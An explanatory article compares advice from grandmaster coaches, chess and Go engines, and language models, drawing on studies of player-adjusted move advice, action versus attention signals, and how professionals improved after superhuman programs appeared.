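# Human expert or superhuman game AI: whose advice to take, and how to judge advice beyond one's own understanding

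## What superhuman game programs are and what advice they give

In chess, Go and several other board games, computer programs play far better than any human. Chess programs passed the best humans for good by about 2005, and a Go program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Most serious players now take advice from programs as well as from human teachers. The two sources sometimes disagree, and the player then has to decide whose advice to follow, usually without being able to work out the right answer alone.

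Chess players call a game-playing program an engine. An engine can report the move it rates highest and its evaluation of a position, which is an estimate of who stands better, assuming strong play from both sides afterwards. The evaluation is given in pawns or as a probability of winning.

Suppose a club player preparing for a tournament expects to reach a certain position as White. She consults Stockfish, a free chess engine, and her coach, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Stockfish ranks a pawn sacrifice first and evaluates it at +0.9, meaning White is better by a little less than a pawn. Her coach tells her to exchange queens and play a quiet endgame, which Stockfish evaluates at only +0.3. The rules forbid engines during play, so she must choose beforehand and then find every later move herself.

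Her choice raises three questions: which move is stronger, which advice will bring her the better result, and who teaches her more. People who argue about engines tend to switch between them.

Chess is a finite game without dice or hidden cards, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play without error. Strictly, the stronger of two moves is the one that keeps the better of these outcomes. When both keep the same outcome, players more loosely call the one with the more comfortable margin stronger. Her result on Saturday also depends on whether she can find the ten accurate moves that the sacrifice requires and whether her opponent can find the defence. What she learns will show only in later games, in positions that neither adviser has mentioned. Stockfish may be right about the move while the coach's advice gets her better results, and either may be the better teacher.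 A rating list measures how well an adviser plays its own games, which is direct evidence only about which move is stronger.

### How an engine arrives at a move

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, divided the problem of computer chess into the two parts that engines still have: a search through possible moves and an evaluation of the positions where the search stops (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*).

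Suppose White has two moves, a capture and a retreat, and Black has two replies to each. The program evaluates the four resulting positions from White's side. The two positions after the retreat score +0.4 and +0.6, and the two after the capture score −1.0 and +3.0. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the retreat is worth +0.4 and the capture −1.0. The program therefore reports the retreat as its move, +0.4 as its evaluation, and the retreat followed by Black's better reply as the best line, which programmers call the principal variation. A real engine does the same thing many moves deep, passing the values back up the tree one level at a time.

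The number of positions multiplies with every move, so engines have to skip most of them. One method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. Once the program has scored the retreat at +0.4 and found one reply to the capture that leaves White at −1.0, it can skip Black's other reply, because the capture can no longer come out ahead. Other pruning relies on rules of thumb and carries some risk. The Spectator's chess columnist says the difficulty is to ignore moves that blunder a queen without also ignoring the brilliant sacrifices that lead to checkmate. An engine's answer therefore depends on how long it runs, and the move it ranks first after two seconds may rank third after two minutes.

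The assumption about Black's reply matters a good deal for advice. The capture was worth +3.0 against an opponent who would have missed the refutation, but the reported −1.0 does not reflect that.

Engines usually evaluate positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which software can convert into an expected win rate. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) say in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that researchers can treat a modern engine's evaluations and best lines as an oracle, provided the engine searches long enough. That is a fair working rule for nearly all positions a club player meets, though engines misjudge some positions.

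### The programs

Stockfish belongs to an older line of engines that includes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both use alpha-beta search. Deep Blue evaluated positions with handwritten rules, such as adding points for a rook and subtracting points for an exposed king. Stockfish did the same for many years, until its developers kept the search but replaced the rules with a neural network, which learns to evaluate positions from examples.

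AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, which guides the search, and an estimate of the likely result. AlphaZero also searches differently, using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time and spends most of its effort on moves that have a high probability and have led to good results so far in the search. DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public, but volunteers built an open version of the same design, Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, one recent version of Leela's network plays at a nearly superhuman level without any search, using only the network's output for the current position.

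KataGo is the Go counterpart of Leela in chess. The programmer David Wu released it as open-source software in 2019, and it too learned mainly from games against itself. It evaluates a position by the probability of winning and by the margin in points, rather than in pawns, because the aim in Go is to surround more territory than the opponent. Go players find the margin useful because a move that lowers the winning chances by a tenth may lose only half a point of territory, and so look less serious by that measure.

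Unlike the other programs, Maia is not superhuman, and its makers did not want it to be. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took the type of network Leela uses and trained it on human games from the website Lichess to predict the move the human played. Maia does no search. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each version predicted best for players near its own band.

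The usual way to make Stockfish play like an amateur is to limit how far it looks ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared fifteen such versions with the recorded choices of real players. At almost every skill level, the strongest versions came closest to the moves players chose. The shallow versions made errors, but not the ones weak players make. A player who wants to know what her opponent will probably do therefore can't find out by weakening Stockfish. Maia was built to make that kind of prediction.

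### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. They predict the expected score, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09.

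The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen of Norway in 2014. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish at about 3653. Under the Elo formula, that 771-point gap means Carlsen at his peak would expect a little over 1 per cent of the points against Stockfish, about what two draws and no wins in a hundred games would give him.

The calculation looks more exact than it is. Stockfish's rating comes from games between computers (the CCRL 40/15 list of March 2026, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026)), while Carlsen's comes from tournaments among humans. A rating measures a player's strength relative to others in the same pool, and these two pools have played hardly any serious games against each other. For the same reason, the notes to LLM Chess, a leaderboard for language models, warn against comparing even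 a chess website's ratings with the international federation's. The true figure for Carlsen could be half a per cent or three per cent, but no plausible correction would make the match close.

The club player can't tell from her own games whether her coach or Stockfish is stronger. Suppose she is rated 1600 and her coach 2500. The rating formula predicts that she would score about half a point in a hundred games against the coach and, if it holds for so large a gap, less than one point in a hundred thousand against Stockfish. In practice she loses every game to both. She knows which is stronger only from their results against other players.

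### What the engine hands over

An engine can supply a move, an evaluation and a line of play. It can do this for several moves at once, so a player can compare a sacrifice at +0.9 with a queen exchange at +0.3, and it can repeat the analysis after every change she makes on the board. She can also ask it the same question forty times, which few coaches would tolerate.

Engines do not give reasons in words, and Bhaskar and colleagues call them "silent experts". The principal variation is a kind of evidence, since it shows what happens if both sides play well, but a 1600 player who reaches the end of a twelve-move line and sees +0.9 may have no idea why White is better. Jacobs reports that the German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls preparing this way "hitting spacebar", after the key that brings up the engine's next move. The player looks strong as long as the opponent follows the prepared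 moves, but may lose without understanding why once the opponent deviates.

An engine also doesn't adapt its advice to the opponent. Stockfish recommends the same move against a nervous junior as against a retired master who has played the same endgame for thirty years. A coach may know both opponents. An engine doesn't plan a player's study either. It can mark all nine mistakes in last week's game, but someone else has to notice that six of them have one cause and that the player should spend the next month on rook endings. Websites and training programs do build lessons on top of engines, but the software's designers create the lessons and the engine only marks the mistakes.

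### Language models are a different kind of adviser

Many people who want a chess move explained now ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its fluent answer may sound like that of a coach with an engine's knowledge. But Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that language models, unlike engines, are not built around an explicit search of the game tree. They treat a game as a sequence of symbols and produce a likely next move. Their explanation may be wrong or may have little to do with how they arrived at the move.

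Language models' playing strength has risen quickly and unevenly. As of mid-November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a rating of 2243 on the scale of the website Lichess, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. The leaderboard converts these ratings to about 2130, 1760 and 1650 on the scale of FIDE, the international federation, though it describes the conversion as rough. On that scale, the leading model would be a strong club player, about 370 points below a typical grandmaster's 2500, and would score about one point in ten games against such a grandmaster. The samples are small. Gemini 4 Carbon's Lichess rating is based on thirteen games and has a 95 per cent interval of 2038 to 2449.

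Language models do not improve steadily at chess as they improve in general. On the same list, OpenAI's successive models, each at its "high" reasoning setting, scored as follows: GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 1072, GPT-5.4 1148, GPT-5.5 378, GPT-5.6 Sol 1587 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 1996. Someone who used GPT-5.5 for other work would not have guessed that it was so much worse at chess than GPT-5.4.

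The measurements also differ. Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above chessbenchllm's figure for the same model at the same setting, although their ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 25 points (2201 and 2178). Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap for Sol, since 2071 is well outside chessbenchllm's interval. Differences in opponents, prompts and the treatment of illegal moves probably all contribute.

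Unlike engines, language models sometimes attempt illegal moves. Claude Fable 5.2 played a legal move at the first attempt 98.2 per cent of the time. If its errors fall at random, it has about an even chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a forty-move game. Under chessbenchllm's rules, a second illegal attempt loses the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models from early 2026 play one another and found that the weaker ones kept up in the opening, fell behind in the middle of the game, and tried more illegal moves the longer it lasted. This pattern is awkward for someone who wants advice, because the models are most dependable in the opening, where books would serve as well.

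All these ratings concern models that play unaided. A chatbot with access to Stockfish can pass on Stockfish's move, and the question is then only whether its commentary fits. Bhaskar and colleagues tried a closer union: they wired a Leela network into a small language model, so that the model could draw on what the network had worked out about a position, and trained the pair to give a move, a line and an explanation together. The result, QUEEN, reached an estimated 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games there. Its prose lagged behind its chess. For the sound use of chess concepts, a language model acting as judge gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which plays some 600 points worse. (The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the margin may flatter it.)

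## Why the strongest move can be the wrong advice

Stockfish ranks the club player's pawn sacrifice above the queen exchange on the assumption that both sides play very well afterwards, but she will have to play White's moves herself on Saturday.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, distinguish two values that a move can have. In simplified form, the two are:

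Q*(m) = expected score after move m if both sides then play perfectly

Qᴴ(m) = expected score after move m if the player then carries on in her usual way

An engine ranks moves approximately by Q*, but a player who wants to score points in a real game needs them ranked by Qᴴ, where H stands for human. The two values are equal when a perfect player faces a perfect opponent. Otherwise they can differ, and the move ranked first by one may be ranked third by the other.

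The value of a piece of advice is then a subtraction:

gain from advising m = Qᴴ(m) − Vᴴ

Here Vᴴ is the score she can expect if she chooses this move and all later ones without advice. If an adviser may step in only once in a game, the best move to advise is by definition the one with the highest Qᴴ, because she will play the rest of the game alone. It takes actual games to find out how often this move differs from the engine's first choice and how much the difference matters.

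### A win that takes five exact moves

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves. Move A wins by force, but only if she finds five exact moves in a row, and any mistake loses. Move B leads to a simple position that is a draw with perfect play, but players like her average 0.60 from it because their opponents make slightly more mistakes than they do. An engine that calculated both lines to the end would rate A at 1 and B at 0.5.

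If she finds each exact move independently with probability p, her expected score from A is p⁵. A player with p = 0.8 scores 0.33, little more than half of what B offers, while a player with p = 0.97 scores 0.86. The two moves are equally good when p⁵ = 0.60, which requires a p of about 0.90, since a player who finds each move 90 per cent of the time finds all five only 59 per cent of the time. The first player should therefore choose B and the second A, even though both see the same position and engine output.

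The break-even point depends on how many accurate moves a line requires and how much a mistake hurts. The club player's sacrifice needs ten accurate moves, and if a single mistake lost the game, she would need a probability of about 0.95 of getting each one right to match a score of 0.60. If a mistake after A only lets the opponent escape with a draw, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5p⁵, and the break-even falls to about 0.72. The player with p = 0.8 now scores 0.66 and should play A. A coach who steers pupils away from every complicated line is therefore giving bad advice when mistakes in that line would do little harm.

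Suppose Black can also err, with a one-in-five chance of a losing mistake before each of the player's five moves. The player with p = 0.8 then scores 0.60 from A. This matches B's score without such mistakes, although B would presumably also score more than 0.60 against such a careless opponent.

Real moves also differ in difficulty. If four of the five are obvious recaptures and the fifth is a quiet king move that nobody looks at, her overall chance equals her chance of finding the king move. She can learn the line at home, which raises p to nearly 1 as long as Black follows it. Once Black leaves it, her p returns to its ordinary value in a position that may still require exact play. This is the danger in what Gustafsson calls "hitting spacebar".

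### How far human results depart from the evaluation

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found that positions an engine rates as equal can favour one side when humans play them. Park studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Players on Lichess reached these positions a total of 16.1 million times in October 2025. White did better than the players' ratings predicted in some of the positions, and Black did in others.

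To rule out chance, Park split the accounts into two groups and tested whether a position's tilt in one group predicted its tilt in the other, comparing positions only with others from the same opening. The slope was 0.69, where 1 would mean the tilt carried over in full and 0 would mean it did not carry over at all. The pattern also appeared in games from June 2026. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking.

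The typical tilt is small, about two percentage points of White's score, or roughly what 13 extra rating points would bring. It may also partly reflect who plays these positions, because people who choose an opening may handle its typical structures better than their rating suggests. However, one would expect the evaluation to do well in popular, quiet, level openings, and lines like move A are a harder case. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the precise sequences engines recommend are often too difficult for most players to carry out, and that the evaluations of those sequences have limited practical value for such players.

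### Weaker programs that made better partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program could be worse at chess but better for a weak partner. They used two team games. In tag team, a strong program and a weak one share the White pieces, another such pair shares Black, and a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it. The partners can't consult, so the weak program may have to move without help in any position the strong one creates. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The weak partner was Maia 1100, the weakest version of Maia.

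The researchers built three strong partners. The simplest added search to Maia, so it looked ahead assuming that everyone plays like an 1100-rated player. The second used a model of each player to simulate the next two half-moves for every possible result of the coin tosses, then chose the move with the best average outcome. For hand and brain, it instead averaged over the moves its partner might make with each piece. The third was Leela retrained on games played by mixed teams.

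Teams led by each of the three programs beat teams led by Leela in both games. The look-ahead program scored 66.5 per cent in the tag-team game, and Maia with search scored 60 per cent at hand and brain. In ordinary chess against Leela, the tag-team versions of the look-ahead and retrained programs scored only 14 and 12.5 per cent, and Maia with search scored 0.5 per cent. Being weaker than Leela was not enough to make a program a better partner for a weak player, because a team with plain Maia in the senior role lost to Leela's team.

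The look-ahead program's own moves were slightly weaker than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while the identical partner on Leela's team lost 4.21. The improvement in the partner's moves was about four times as large as the loss on the program's own.

Some of that gain came from making the game harder for the weak player on the other team. In hand and brain, this was the main source of gain for the most successful program, Maia with search. It led its own partner to slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen unaided, but gained overall because the opponents' replies were worse still. A club player will happily take points won that way, but they depend on the opponent making those mistakes. Programs built around an 1100 player did not always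 win when the weak players were of 1900 strength. The researchers suggest this was probably because the programs had played inferior moves as traps that a 1900 player does not fall into. Programs built around a 1900 player beat Leela's teams in every case when the weak players were of 1100 strength, and in all but one when they were of 1900 strength, the exception being Maia with search, which gained nothing in the tag-team game. An adviser who is unsure how strong the players are would therefore do well to guess high.

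Two partners of equal strength can need different positions if they make different mistakes. Hamade and colleagues set a shallow version of Stockfish to play at the level of Maia 1100, and found that the program retrained with Maia did not help it, since shallow engines make different mistakes from human beginners. But even a rough model of a particular player still helped. With 23 partners that imitated individual Lichess players, the look-ahead program used only the generic Maia of the nearest rating, and it still beat Leela's team significantly in 18 cases, with a median score of 53.3 per cent.

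All these partners were programs, and a program that imitates an 1100 player doesn't get nervous or forget its plan.

### A test with human players

Narayanan and colleagues retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games to predict the next move and the eventual result for any rating between 400 and 2800. This gave them an estimate of Qᴴ for a typical player of each rating. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings and compared three moves: the one the human had played, Stockfish's first choice, and the one with the highest Qᴴ. To compare them, they had the network play out 64 continuations after each move.

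The player-adjusted move did best at every rating. At 800 it beat Stockfish's choice by a little over two percentage points, and at 2400 by about 0.3. The test favored it, since the network that picked the move also played the continuation. Even so, the average gains are small, so in most positions it can't matter much whose single move the player takes.

For the human study, the researchers selected 100 positions in which the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the player-adjusted move over both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice. Twenty members of local chess clubs, rated from 800 to 2400, each played 30 games from these positions against a program imitating a player of suitable strength. Each game began with the advised move already played. That move was Stockfish's in ten games, the player-adjusted one in ten, and the original human player's in ten.

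Players rated under 2000 scored significantly better after the player-adjusted move than after either of the others. In the lowest-rated group, it beat Stockfish's move by over 35 points. For players between 2000 and 2400 there was no difference, although the network had predicted a 20-point difference for them too. It had evidently underestimated how well strong players would follow up Stockfish's moves.

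Because the researchers chose the positions for their expected effect, the 35 points don't measure how often a player will meet such positions. They do show that such positions exist and that a model can identify them in advance for real people of modest strength. Only seven of the twenty players were in the top group, which is a small sample for concluding that there was no difference, but the direction of the result agrees with the simulation, in which stronger players had less to gain by departing from the engine.

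Narayanan and colleagues also simulated whole games in which the adviser could step in repeatedly. The player-adjusted advice was better when it covered no more than about half the moves for 800-rated players, or about one move in twenty for 2400-rated players. Beyond those limits, Stockfish's advice was better. This makes sense because the more moves the engine supplies, the closer the game comes to the strong play on which its ranking of moves is based. Stockfish is therefore the better adviser for someone who can follow it on every move, but a risky one for a player who takes a single sharp move from it and then has to continue alone.

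The simulations also suggested where weak players most need help. When the system gave advice on about one move in twenty, the positions it chose for 800-rated players were 19 percentage points more likely than others to feature an exposed enemy king. For 2000-rated players, the difference was about 5 points. The researchers' tentative explanation is that beginners get an attack and can't finish it.

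### Telling a player what to do, or only when to think

The players in that human study started from a position where the move had already been made, so they didn't receive advice in the ordinary sense. Advice given during a game may also change how the player thinks afterwards, and so change p.

*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a working paper by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, reports an experiment on this, which they also describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 chess players from 55 countries played full games under three conditions. They ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 had official master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same kind of moment as important without suggesting a move (an attention signal).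 In the rest, they had no help. The researchers looked at the quality of the move when the signal came, the moves after it, and the results of the games.

Players who were given the move by an action signal played better on that turn. But in the moves that followed, they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and had trouble finding their rhythm again. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

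Attention signals improved the immediate move less than action signals did, but they also improved later play. They alone gave experts over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals. Novices benefited less, presumably because being told to think carefully does not help a player who wouldn't recognise the right move. Players did better with either kind of signal than with no help, so the later drop did not cancel the whole gain from action signals. Apart from the 70 per cent, the article gives only the direction of the effects, so it is unclear how much of the gain the drop cancelled.

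The drop could have two causes. The engine's move may lead to positions that are harder for this player to handle, as in the games of Narayanan and colleagues, or the player may be unprepared for the positions that follow. A player who finds a sacrifice herself has usually looked at the main replies and knows how she intends to answer each, whereas a player who is given the sacrifice has only the move. Poulidis and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which the signal interrupts the player's thinking and reduces effort. The attention signals support them to some extent, because an alert supplies no move, yet play improved for several moves after it. But the alert also led players to choose better moves and so reach different positions, so this result does not separate the two causes.

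In the five-move example, suppose a player would find each exact move with probability 0.92 after working out move A herself, but 0.88 after merely being told it. These figures are invented, but the shift is modest. Her expected score from A falls from 0.66 to 0.53, while B offers 0.60, so A is the better move for her only if she finds it herself. An adviser who wants her to play A would have to give her some of the follow-up as well, or tell her that the moment is critical and let her look.

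### Second-best moves at the top

Grandmasters find far more of the exact moves, and in the study by Narayanan and colleagues even players rated above 2000 did no worse with Stockfish's choice. Yet because of their opponents, some of the world's best players now deliberately play moves that engines rank lower.

Everyone at that level prepares with the same software, so an engine's top-ranked move causes little trouble for an opponent who has already learned the reply. According to Jacobs, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked lines that both sides know to be equal. All twelve classical games of the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana ended in draws.

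At the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger for the world title, grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez opening with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commentating, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to start thinking on his own, and Praggnanandhaa won. In another game at the same event, Hikaru Nakamura chose a slightly weaker and much less studied branch of a main opening, and drew.

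One win and one draw are weak evidence about whether the method works, especially since journalists choose which games to report. But the reasoning is sound, and it doesn't require distrusting engines. A player who has studied the inferior line at home keeps his own p high and lowers his opponent's. He uses the engine's evaluation to see how much he gives up if the opponent finds every right move, and his knowledge of people to decide whether to play the line anyway. Giving up a fifth of a pawn may be worthwhile if it makes the opponent use an hour of clock time.

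In hand-and-brain chess, one player (the brain) names the type of piece to move, and a partner (the hand) chooses the move. Hamade and colleagues cite Nakamura as saying that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often makes choices he knows are sub-optimal because they suit the partner who has to carry them out.

### When the coach is the better adviser

A player has more reason to follow a coach than an engine when the engine's line is long and a mistake in it would do serious damage, when a simpler move is evaluated only slightly lower, and when the player must continue without help. This reason is strongest for players rated below about 2000. Stockfish's +0.9 for its own move against +0.3 for the queen exchange fits these conditions fairly well. If the coach's quiet move were evaluated at −2, the player would need a much better reason to trust it.

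None of these experiments included a human coach, so the coach's advantage is an inference. It depends on a grandmaster being able to judge what a 1600-rated player will find difficult, and someone who has spotted the right king move instantly for thirty years may not remember that it was ever hard. Coaches also misjudge positions. In the simulations with 800-rated players, advice that was perfectly tailored by the network's own estimate gained only about two points over Stockfish's in an average position. A coach who habitually departs from the engine's advice can easily lose more than that through ordinary errors. The coach's advantage, if it exists, comes from recognizing the few positions where departing from the engine helps.

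The player can check part of this herself before Saturday by playing ten games from the position after the sacrifice, and ten from the position after the queen exchange, against a program of about her opponent's strength. The results will give only crude estimates of her score from each position, but they estimate Qᴴ directly, which neither the +0.9 nor the coach's opinion does. Losing eight of the ten games with the sacrifice would be reason enough not to play it.

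One reply to the case for the coach is that software could model the player too. The player-adjusted adviser in the study by Narayanan and colleagues did this using only a rating, and it worked for the players who needed it most. Newer models use more information. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) trains a separate small network for each 100-point rating band to predict a blitz player's next move, thinking time and result from the position, the recent moves and the clock. These networks predict human moves better than Maia-2, a successor of Maia, in every band. The clock matters because a player's p may fall from 0.95 with an hour left to 0.7 with thirty seconds left.

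The reply is right to that extent. A program can also estimate roughly what a 1600 player can manage, and it can draw on millions of games, where a coach has seen perhaps a few hundred pupils. But a coach may still know how this player differs from other 1600s, for example that she has practised rook endings all month or that she panics when her king is exposed. A model could detect the panic from enough of her games, and Hamade and colleagues already used models of individual players, but it could not detect the practice until she had played games that reflected it. The models are weaker guides for strong players, as the failed prediction for the 2000–2400 group showed. For those players, the engine's first choice remains hard to improve on unless the adviser knows something about the opponent.

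## Learning from a program and learning from a human teacher

Suppose the club player wants to do well on Saturday and also to raise her rating from 1600 to 1800 within a year. An adviser who can tell her the best move in any position may not help her much with raising her rating.

Noël Studer, a grandmaster and coach, separates two kinds of advice in *Why You Should Avoid Grandmaster Advice (Sometimes)*. Chess advice is about a position, for example that taking the knight on f6 is best, and why. Chess improvement advice is about what the player should do to get better, such as study tactics, sleep better or stop learning so many openings. For chess advice, Studer's rule of thumb is that a player should listen to stronger players if she can follow what they say and they know the type of position better than she does. For improvement advice, he asks for "proof of concept", meaning that the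 adviser should have made the same progress or helped similar pupils make it, which a high rating alone doesn't prove.

Studer is writing about human advisers, but the distinction between chess advice and improvement advice also applies to engines. Stockfish is better qualified to give chess advice than any grandmaster, but it gives no advice on how to improve. A player can learn from it only by playing against it or by comparing its moves with her own. The records of professional Go and tournament chess offer some evidence of whether people improve that way.

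### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so if their tournament moves get better, they must have learned something beforehand. Programs also overtook professionals at a fairly definite time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than the best human.

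Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. In every position they had KataGo choose a move of its own, then estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the one the human played:

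quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who chooses a move worth 53 per cent when KataGo has one worth 56 scores 97.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose steeply. To see whether players had also become more original, the researchers looked in each game for the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. This move tends to come later every year because the stock of old games grows, but it came earlier after superhuman programs arrived.

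These first new moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points, and all other moves by about 0.6. Before players had the programs, a first new move was on average 0.6 points worse than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was less than 0.1 points worse. These small gains can add up, because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If she gained 0.6 points on each and her opponent gained nothing, she would be roughly 18 points ahead by move 60, but in reality her opponents had the same programs.

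Memorising the programs' moves probably accounts for part of the professionals' improvement, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it. About 40 per cent of their moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues removed those, the quality of the remaining moves showed a similar rise. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had become unique by move 21. It even rose for the move a player made just after the opponent left KataGo's preferred sequence, when someone who had only memorised that sequence should be lost. Memorisation could still have helped in unique games, because a sequence learned for one corner of the board stays useful when the other three corners are unfamiliar.

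Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, studied a shorter period more closely, using 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the public release of a superhuman program, the average professional move lost 2.47 percentage points of winning probability compared with the program's best move. After the release, this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 per cent. Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. The largest improvement came early in the game. Professionals at every level improved, though weaker players improved more than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones.

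Every professional got access at about the same time, so neither study could compare them with players who had no access. Something else might have raised the standard of play in those years. That seems unlikely, because the standard had been flat for six decades before then, and the players' moves also came to agree more often with the program's first choices.

A third study suggests more caution about how much of modern Go to credit to the programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured style in top tournament games from 1980 to 2026. Their measure, strategic tension, is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They treated each group of stones and each contested area as a node in a network. Then they placed an extra stone at a random point and had KataGo estimate how the likely ownership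 of each node shifted. Nodes whose ownership shifted together got a strong link, especially if they were close to each other. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many strong links connect. One move can then affect several fights at once.

Tension stayed level until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level. The rise began well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which already used Monte Carlo tree search. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, so it is hard to see what a professional would have learned from them. Human players' style may have been moving in that direction anyway. The starting date is also approximate, because each four-year period has about 150 games.

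None of this contradicts the flat line that Shin and colleagues found for the years before 2016, because tension isn't a measure of strength. Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, since beginners get into tangled fights that stronger players avoid.

Cerioli and colleagues also counted the errors of recent professionals in games that were still close, defining an error as a move that lost more than three points of territory. The professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves. Their error rate then rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in the middle of the game and approached 15 per cent near the end. Fatigue and the clock probably contribute, but the pattern fits Choi and colleagues' finding that players learn most from a program about positions they will meet again.

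### Chess computers as sparring partners

The first commercial chess computers played like amateurs at best. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses them to compare players who had access to a machine with players who did not, a comparison that was not possible in the Go research. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but in the Soviet Union they were practically unobtainable until 1989. The study follows over 20,000 players from the two regions through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

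Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average. Under the rating formula, that lifts a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent. The average includes everyone who could have bought a computer, even those who never did, so the people who trained with one probably gained more. Western players and those in the comparison region had developed in parallel before 1977. The Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989.

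The details suggest that chess computers caused the improvement, rather than one of the many other differences between Western Europe and the Soviet Union. Early computers played the same opening every time they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves, and players improved more with White. Only players weaker than the best computers of the day improved. Players with few chess events nearby improved most, as one would expect if computers substituted for human partners they didn't have.

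Computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents. Players with access to them became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to a lack of practice, because a computer doesn't tire in the fourth hour and leave a rook undefended. If they are right, a modern engine at full strength should be worse for practising this skill than the machines of 1980, which sometimes made mistakes. Maia, which makes humanlike mistakes, would be the obvious remedy, but that would need to be tested.

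### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The professionals had to work out for themselves the ideas behind their programs' moves. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which describes an attempt to find specific ideas in AlphaZero that humans lack and teach them to strong players.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers before it estimates anything. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find candidates, they took positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one plan to another and followed both plans for several moves. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

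v · z(preferred plan) ≥ v · z(rejected plan)

at each step, where z is the network's list of numbers for the position reached. Many directions can satisfy this, and the researchers looked for one that relied on as few of the numbers as possible.

A direction found this way may still mean nothing to anyone else, so the researchers first checked whether it could be taught to a program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that did not yet play well in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept if this version now chose the finished AlphaZero's moves more often. To find concepts that human players did not already have, they also compared the network's lists from AlphaZero's own games with its lists from human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better.

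In the human trial that followed, four grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles built on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and lines in similar positions, and then attempted a new set. No one explained the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the second set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

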